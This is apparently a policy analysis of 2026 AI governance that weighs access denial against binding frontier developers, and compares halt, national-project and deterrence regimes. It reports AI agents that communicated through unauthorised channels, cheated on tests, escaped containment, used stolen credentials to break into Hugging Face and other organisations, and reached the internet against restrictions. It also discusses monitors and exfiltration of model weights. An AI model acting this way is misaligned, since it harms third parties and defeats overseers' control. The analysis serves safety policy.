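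The disruption did bring the government some benefits. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

### Approval customer by customer

On 26 June, OpenAI said it would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol from launch to customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 at first. The administration had asked for the restriction while it reviewed cybersecurity risks. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but it admitted that there could be unforeseen risks. It called the arrangement a temporary step towards wider availability "in the coming weeks",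 and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were choosing the customers company by company, with no law or oversight.

By mid-July the arrangement had spread, and Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partners under a programme called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called participation voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

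The order of 2 June required the voluntary framework to be designed by about 1 August. By mid-October the government had still not published a framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter for safety as well as trade, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

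### Break-ins that began inside the developers

While officials were deciding who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was testing a model it never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 and describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them in many of the training environments. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission.

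An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests after repairing the affected system. From 10 July, agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face. They took more credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

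The test conditions made an attack more likely. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the filters it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It had also set tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took increasing risks. A few refused to join in and wrote that the attack was unethical.

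OpenAI gave some access to outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent a total of six days at the company and took no payment from it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, and the internal model for most of the rest.

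The investigation covered almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July. It also left out OpenAI's response and the quality of its safeguards. Claims about what would have stopped the attack therefore come from OpenAI alone.

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. As at OpenAI, the safeguards used on released models were off.

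In the most damaging of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incident.

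The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a case. In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, about seven months before anyone at the company knew. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Before Anthropic disclosed the January case, Rep. Casar's office had already noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

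Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It changed its mind after more tests, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

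This misalignment is mild compared with the scenarios that worry MIRI. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight, but the model did something Anthropic had tried to train it not to do. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. They did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so these figures may not carry over to real systems.

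On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had provided internet access on purpose this time, and the safeguards were again off. A review of dangerous abilities before release, like the American one, needs tests of this sort, so a badly contained review can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

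### Pauses and a shelved model

The developers then temporarily restricted their own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller models and its new safeguards. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and for several weeks paused the training tasks it considered riskier. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause.

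OpenAI had to pause training of its top models again in September. It said the trigger was an agent in training that had got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

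These pauses show that leading developers can stop some training without being forced to, at least for weeks. They are weaker evidence that developers will stop in time. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May but paused its training only after the attack on Hugging Face. Each company also decided for itself which work was too risky and when to resume.

Anthropic had slowed down earlier, with mixed results. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model learned to win rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. When it later trained a model on 80 tasks with such flaws, the model attacked simulated systems outside its test environment. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The company thinks the earlier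 repairs may have prevented worse incidents, and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to the incidents that did happen. This supports giving developers time to fix their training, though the month in April was not enough.

### Which control would have helped

The table separates the misuse officials feared from the harm that happened. "Binding the frontier" covers both a cap on training and enforceable rules for internal use, because the two would have had different effects.

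| Danger | Denial to outsiders | Binding the frontier | What neither would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers misuse Mythos-class models | Would probably prevent some attacks while access stayed restricted | A training cap would delay the ability; rules for internal use would do little | Attacks with weaker models already on sale |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI was running its own models | A cap would have prevented it; mandatory monitoring and a stop in May might have | Human attackers using the same weaknesses |
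| Claude models break in during tests by Anthropic and the UK institute | Only the UK incident, by refusing the institute access | A cap would have prevented it; rules on containment probably would have too | Human attackers using the victims' weak passwords |

The entries for denial in the first row are the hardest to check. A hacker who fails to get onto a partner list doesn't report the attack he would have made, so successful denial leaves almost no record, while a break-in by a company's own agents leaves thousands of pages of logs. Counting incidents would therefore make denial look less useful than it is. But the quiet months after the release of Mythos Preview don't prove that vetted access worked, since attackers may have lacked the skill or interest to use such a model.

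The evidence against relying on denial for the second danger is much clearer. Internal Model 1 would never have entered the 30-day federal review, which comes before a planned release to trusted partners, because OpenAI planned no such release. GPT-5.6 Sol did get a restricted release, but the customer list did not limit OpenAI's own use of the model. About two weeks after the government approved the first customers, agents running Sol inside OpenAI took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

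The June directive also overlooked the developer's own testing. When the government barred foreigners from Mythos 5, officials were concerned with what a customer might get the model to do. By then, Claude models had already broken into real systems during tests in January and April, and nobody at Anthropic knew. Even far stricter customer rules would not have affected those tests. Anthropic disclosed in August that it too had an internal model it didn't plan to release, so Internal Model 1 is not the only one.

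Moving the review to before internal use would close part of that gap, but the reviewers would need tests that worked. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. A regulator relying on the same audits would probably have approved the model. A duty to disclose is not enough either. California's SB 53 already required plans and reports covering internal use in 2026, and it didn't prevent these incidents.

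Monitoring that can stop a run looks more promising. OpenAI estimates that its present system for reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system after studying the incident, so it may do less well on the next one. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Another set, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

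A training cap as low as MIRI's would almost certainly have prevented all of the break-ins, because nobody would have trained the models involved. But better isolation of the test environments, a much less burdensome measure, might have been enough. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its partner had isolated the environments as intended. Better isolation would also have made the attack on Hugging Face harder, although OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that the company had tried to seal. The events are therefore strong evidence for enforceable rules on internal use and weaker evidence for limits on training. The case for a cap becomes stronger if models get better at defeating containment faster than developers can improve it.

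The unusual test conditions may explain some of the behaviour. In every break-in, people had told a model to hack something and had weakened or removed its safeguards. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI's account is less reassuring, because its agents had begun exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet during training, weeks before the test that led them to Hugging Face.

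All these incidents also involved computers, and none was a catastrophe. Companies could revoke stolen passwords, repair the flaws and change how they tested. OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, fears it might be the last one people get. The events of 2026 do not test whether denying access would stop terrorists who want to release a biological virus. Keeping even one such group from a model could matter more than anything the access restrictions achieved against hackers.

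## Where the two sets of requirements conflict and where they agree

A regime against misuse and a regime against misalignment need different things from the same companies, chips and governments.

| | Against misuse by outsiders | Against misalignment at leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to restrict | People who seem dangerous | Every leading developer, however trustworthy |
| When to act | Before release or theft | Before training and internal use |
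| Information about models | Secret from almost everyone | Open to outside inspectors |
| Chips | Withhold them from hostile states | Count them everywhere, with those states' agreement |
| Who holds capable AI | As few people as possible | Nobody whom inspectors can't reach |
| What the model should do | Refuse harmful requests | Pursue the aims its developers intended and accept correction |

A government can handle some of these differences by adding rules. For example, it can license a company's training runs and also make the company check its customers. Cases are harder when a measure against one danger weakens protection against the other.

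### Secrecy and inspection

Each extra person or site with access to a model gives a thief another target. If each site holding a copy of the weights had an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, ten sites would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak. Someone who fears theft will therefore want few sites and few people with access.

Inspectors need more access than customers do. Anyone who can send a model questions can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that, for now, only a model's designers have the access needed to work on its internal activity, unless the weights are public or stolen. An inspector looking for an aim that the model hides may need that access too.

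A dispute over the UK AI Security Institute made this conflict public in September 2026. The institute routinely tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until US officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and officials wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models.

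A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and an unnamed American official defended the policy. What the companies did is less certain. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to certain US organisations, but that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the institute would not get the models the two companies had launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this.

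On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would have access to the leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list every model under test. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The confirmed facts are an American request, one model that the institute didn't get, and restored access about three weeks after the first reports.

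The American position had some merit. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests, so sharing a model carries some risk even with a competent ally. But the federal review tests only for hacking ability and could miss a model with unwanted aims.

Inspectors can, however, examine the model on the developer's machines, in its building, and leave with only their findings. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted come close to this. Working this way protects the weights well but protects know-how less well, because an evaluator who learns how a training method works will still know it after leaving. This is a serious problem mainly when the inspectors work for a rival rather than an ally.

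### Denying chips to a state whose consent is needed

A shared limit on training needs the agreement of the same states that chip controls are meant to hold back. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and China has 200,000, and both promise not to train any model that would take 10²⁷ FLOP. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could finish such a model in about a month with its chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, while China would need about five months. China would therefore be signing an agreement whose failure favours its rival. But China is already behind without an agreement, so a shortage of chips may increase its interest in a limit as well as its distrust of one.

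The talks of autumn 2026 come closest to a test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later Xi Jinping visited the White House, where he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

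The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

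Six days after that speech, the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips, which took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* called the restrictions another point of tension before the meeting. Katten reports that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Bessent's department was working on cooperation with China while also restricting its access to chips.

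On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He considered this one of the main results of the trip. The broadcaster VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, so it rests on Bessent's spoken account, with no published definition of a "major" operation or of what the person must do. Even if written down, it would not restrict what a company trains or how it uses its own models.

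The chip controls did not stop the two governments from agreeing to talk and to warn each other. That is little evidence that they would accept a cap on training, because a telephone line doesn't require either side to give up any AI. Washington was the more visible obstacle. Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's position was easier to take, since the leader loses most from a slowdown. But Washington's position suggests that denying chips to a rival can also make the state that denies them less willing to slow down. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that believes this will be reluctant to stop while it is ahead.

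Chips can also be a bargaining tool. MIRI's draft treaty offers countries access to them in return for inspection, which gives countries that are denied chips a reason to join. The offer becomes less attractive as a country becomes able to make more of its own. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy with a licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to make the trade, but each year of denial gives China more reason to finish the factories that would make the offer unattractive.

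### Fewer holders and stronger insiders

Denying most people access to capable AI leaves it with a small number of companies and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

They start from the fact that a coup has always needed soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the state running, any of whom may refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later took part in a coup. A few insiders could also keep for themselves AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design,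 and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

Denial most directly makes the last route easier, because that route depends on a gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has, and denial creates such a gap. In July 2026 the White House was choosing which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Constantin described as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government. Nothing suggests that anyone planned to abuse the arrangement, but it would be useful to someone who did. Human involvement in military decisions helps only if many humans are involved, and an army of machines taking orders from a single president would satisfy the formula Bessent described.

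Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, but they do not conclude that everyone should have the weights. They also want projects to enforce rules on how their own leaders may use these systems, and to have auditors check these systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

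Giving enough people access to prevent a monopoly seems largely compatible with denying access to malicious users. If willing mass murderers are as rare as Bostrom suggests, a group of 10,000 people would probably include none, and the same group could be enough to end a monopoly if it were spread across a legislature, courts, the armed forces, universities and competing companies. The main added risk is that one of them gets hacked or bribed. Having them use the AI on the developer's machines, with monitoring, limits that risk. The plan fails if the person who decides on access is the one planning a coup, so the list of approved users can't depend on one office.

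A limit on frontier training reduces this danger by stopping insiders from pulling further ahead, but it may also increase the danger by preserving the lead of whoever already has the best model and the right to enforce the limit.

### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with an apparent dilemma about AGI. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AGI with goals nobody intended has a reason to take them from humanity. If developers solve that problem, the AGI pursues the goals of whoever controls it, and some people have terrible goals. They argue that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard and often practically impossible. Someone planning a dictatorship, for example, needs an AI that keeps to the plan over many steps.

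They then ask which techniques have this effect and discuss two groups, one of which is learning from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In constitutional AI, another model gives most of that feedback. Both methods usually aim at a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to malicious users as well as legitimate ones. Harmlessness counteracts this, but a small amount of further training can remove it. Constitutional AI's own developers conceded that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

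The other group is representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, for example by strengthening a pattern linked to honesty. The same tool can strengthen dishonesty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a similar worry about corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. An AI that lets its developers change its goals may also let a thief or a dictator change them.

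They reject the philosopher Simon Friederich's claim that the tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment". He holds that a fully aligned AGI by definition does whatever its operators want. They reply that the answer depends on whose goals count. If the AI serves everyone whose interests matter morally, that group includes any potential victim. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out someone's plan for world domination. Developers could also give it limited goals, such as designing one vaccine by a set date, or build systems that rely on learned habits instead of long-range planning.

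The two philosophers admit that these possibilities are weaker in practice than in principle. An AI built to serve everyone stops doing so once someone with access to its weights retrains it. They see more promise in robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. This research makes jailbreaks harder without making the model easier to steer, though it would also make a model's bad goals harder to change.

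They call their conclusion "necessarily speculative". The argument is much stronger for people who control a model's weights, including the developer's own leaders, than for customers who use the model on the developer's machines. Those customers can't choose how to align it, and they face filters and monitoring. The argument also applies to helping rival states. Giving a hostile government good alignment methods would make it less likely to lose control of its AI, but more likely to get an obedient weapon.

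Alignment work on today's models may add only modestly to the risk of misuse, because the models already follow instructions well enough to be useful to criminals. A method for detecting hidden aims would give criminals little they don't already have, but a method for making a model obey its owner perfectly would help a dictator a lot. Someone funding alignment research could therefore reasonably favour detection.

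Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect rules and institutions to cause fewer such conflicts than technical methods. Outside risk assessments, clear liability, identity checks on customers and less racing between developers should each reduce at least one danger without increasing the other. They make an exception for publishing model weights, which helps independent safety researchers and spreads power but gives more people the chance to do harm.

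### Four measures that serve both sides

The two sets of requirements agree most clearly on keeping weights secure. Security stops thieves and also keeps a misaligned model from sending a copy of itself somewhere its developers can't turn it off. A cap on outgoing data works against both. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If the machines that hold it could send out only 1 gigabyte a day, a full copy would take about five and a half years to leave. The cap suits internal use better than a popular public service, which has to send out far more than a gigabyte of text a day.

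The two dangers may call for different levels of security. Protection against a criminal gang, roughly the third of RAND's five levels, might be enough for someone worried about terrorists. A developer that pauses because its model looks misaligned also needs protection against major intelligence services, or a rival state could steal the model and continue developing it. No level of security stops a misaligned model from doing damage with the access its developer has given it.

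Chip tracking helps to find smuggled chips and to check that nobody is training above an agreed limit. The customer checks under the November rule already provide some of the information needed, and National Law Review notes that suppliers are expected to keep records of them. But these records show who is using the chips. To enforce a cap on training, an inspector would also need logs of what the chips are computing, including logs from American companies at home, which an export rule doesn't cover. Tracking becomes less useful against both dangers as training gets cheaper, and it can't prevent harm from a model that already exists.

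Incident reports let other people look for the same problem. Anthropic, for example, found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure. Reports of misuse could also help one company recognise a customer whom another has just banned. The people who most need a report may be outside the United States and China, the two countries with a hotline. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, as Business Standard reported, and the hotline would not have helped him. Each report also needs a full version and a less detailed one, because a full description of a jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. Reports come too late for the first victim, and they depend on someone noticing the incident.

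Being able to halt a model helps against either danger while the model stays on machines its developer controls. Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw a model from every customer, and OpenAI later showed that it could pause training. Halting can't prevent misuse once outsiders have the weights, and its use against misalignment depends on someone recognising the danger in time and being willing to fall behind competitors. An official with the power to shut down any company's model could abuse it by switching off every system except the one his own side uses, so a second body should have to confirm the order within days.

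Halting a model avoids part of the problem with corrigibility. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre works without the model's cooperation, and a criminal who gets hold of it can stop the model but can't give it new goals. A reliable way to stop a model therefore carries less risk of misuse than a reliable way to redirect it, which matters if developers have to choose which to build first.

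## Which proposed regimes cover both dangers

Barnett and Scher compare four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence so that it can control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" is close to the present arrangement, with private companies in charge and few rules. In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers hold one another back by threatening to damage each other's AI projects. The authors rate each scenario for loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in, such as a permanent global dictatorship. These are their ratings for loss of control and misuse:

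| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low |
| US National Project | High | Low |
| Light-Touch | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low |

A halt rates low on both risks because it gives researchers time to learn how to control AI and the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorists. The national project rates high on loss of control because it rushes to automate AI research before anyone can align the result. It rates low on misuse because a single project can apply safeguards and limit who gets its models. Under the light-touch approach, companies race each other, fail to protect their weights from foreign states, and publish capable models. Threats of sabotage would slow development, so loss of control drops to the middle rating. Misuse is low because the sabotage scenario largely depends on security good enough to keep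 models from terrorists.

Barnett and Scher favour the halt and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". They believe that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default, so they give low ratings to any scenario that builds it soon. Their rating of the halt assumes that countries carry it out, and a halt that half the world ignored would deserve a lower one. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately.

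*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, compares cooperative development under shared safety rules, a strategic advantage for one country or alliance, and a global moratorium. It argues that the best choice depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI transforms the world. If alignment is fairly easy, a country that gets ahead can probably control what it builds, so seeking an advantage looks more reasonable, especially when time is short. Cooperation suits a middle range, where alignment takes a lot of work but can be achieved in time. A moratorium would be very difficult to bring about, but it makes the most sense if alignment is extremely hard.

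By this reasoning, MIRI's ratings apply only if alignment is very hard. If alignment turned out to be easy, the national project's rating for loss of control would be much better, and the main worry would be what its leaders did with an obedient superintelligence. The halt would no longer have its biggest advantage, though its drawbacks would remain.

### An international halt

A halt meets most of the requirements for addressing misalignment. It binds every developer, however trustworthy, and stops dangerous training before it produces a model that developers could lose control of. It also prevents misuse that depends on abilities no model has yet, because a model that was never trained can't be stolen or downloaded. Defenders could use the halt to prepare for abilities that today's models almost have.

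A halt by treaty does much less about models that people have already released. A terrorist who has downloaded an open-weight model still has it when the treaty takes effect, and can keep looking for better ways to use it. Barnett and Scher ask how far AI could spread before a halt became infeasible. Models that are good at AI research are a particular problem, because copies of them would let more groups continue the work that countries had agreed to stop. Someone who wants a halt later therefore has a reason to support restricting access to models now, even if terrorism doesn't worry them.

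The timing is also difficult. Barnett and Scher accept that governments lack the political will for a halt, so their immediate request is for the off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work when leaders decide to. Until leaders use it, companies keep training models and using them internally, and the low ratings don't yet apply. Barnett and Scher warn that a false alarm could be costly and that acting too late could be fatal.

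One proposal divides a halt into stages. Governments might first deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. They would then pause dangerous work for months or years while they set up a moratorium that could last decades. The United States might pause alone at first, which would give it time to negotiate and show other countries that it was willing to make sacrifices for safety. If the American lead was small, China would have to stop at the same time.

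### A single national project

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner is a prominent advocate of an American AI project. Barnett and Scher expect such a project to aim to keep powerful AI from rival states and terrorists while improving its own. It might first automate AI research, then use the faster progress to build superintelligence, which it could use to shut down competing projects or make other countries submit to American rules.

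Much of this would appeal to someone who fears only outsiders. One heavily guarded organisation would hold the strongest American models. No company would publish the models' weights to win customers, and the intelligence services could help protect the weights.

If the US government merged the American AI companies into a single project, nothing outside the project would bind it, because the government, which would normally enforce limits, would be running it and trying to win. The merger would end the race between the companies and let one management impose a single safety standard. But the race with China would continue, and so would the pressure to cut safety.

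Barnett and Scher want any such project to have a plan for recognising when its approach has become too dangerous, but the project's own staff would have to admit it. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to correct the project. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and let METR and Redwood Research study its agents' records, whereas a military programme could classify a similar failure.

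A project with an overwhelming lead could use that lead to impose a halt on everyone. Barnett and Scher consider this a possible route, though it would leave one country with largely unchecked power over the others. They also rate the risk of war as high, because rivals might attack the project before it succeeded.

### Deterrence by sabotage with nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* deals with terrorists through its three nonproliferation pillars, and with superpowers through deterrence. It predicts that each superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate everyone else, so neither could safely race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

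In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, with China as the saboteur for simplicity. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, which he considers about 70 per cent likely. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI by six months or more.

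The attacks might start with hacking a training run or secretly hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. More extreme options include missile strikes and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the United States. Delaney thinks the milder options are much more likely.

Critics doubt that rivals would have enough information to act in time. Barnett and Scher point out that each state must be able to detect a dangerous project and sabotage it before it gains a decisive advantage. That seems feasible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but it would become harder if developers moved underground or spread training over many sites.

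It is also unclear when a state should attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Delaney suggests that the United States could keep adding a little more computing power and never give China an obvious moment to respond. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, argues that once AI takes over AI research, superintelligence might arrive within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react.

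Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves is a usable red line. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. If a state misjudged the line, mild sabotage could serve as a warning.

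Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility into rivals' projects would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to discuss red lines, agree on escalation steps and open their projects to inspection.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on red lines is fairly persuasive, although a ban on fully autonomous research would take effect late. Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors, and a company could gradually reduce the human share of the work before the ban applied. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on visibility is weaker. It shows that MAIM may be no worse than an unrestrained race, but inspections require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. They think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. Delaney also thinks a lasting arrangement would depend on inspections.

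The two parts of the strategy also require different levels of security from developers. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. Delaney accordingly lists giving up on the highest level of cybersecurity as one policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. A foreign agency that can break in to damage a training run may also be able to steal the weights.

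Sabotage lets someone outside the developer stop training, which is needed to guard against misalignment. But the saboteur would mainly look for threats to its own power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to worry about losing control of fully automated AI research, so in that case the fear of losing power to a rival overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI. The two overlap much less when a misaligned model is in ordinary internal use. China, for example, would have had little reason to bomb a data centre over the attack on Hugging Face. Two rivals that advanced slowly together might not alarm each other at all, even if both were making the same mistake in alignment.

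### A joint international project

Rivals could also stop racing by building advanced AI together. Barnett and Scher mention a single scientific project, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, as one way to resume work after a halt. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

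The ban matters as much as the laboratory, because without it the consortium would be one more competitor and the fastest private company would still set the pace of development. The ban makes the proposal a halt with an exception for the consortium, so it needs the same inspectors and chip controls as any other halt.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. But a single joint project may be sincerely wrong about how safe its AI is, and no independent project would be using different methods that might reveal the error.

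Its governing board might catch some errors that a national project would miss, because members would have different interests and their own experts. But they would all still want a return on their money. The board would be a stronger check if any one member could stop the project than if stopping required everyone's consent.

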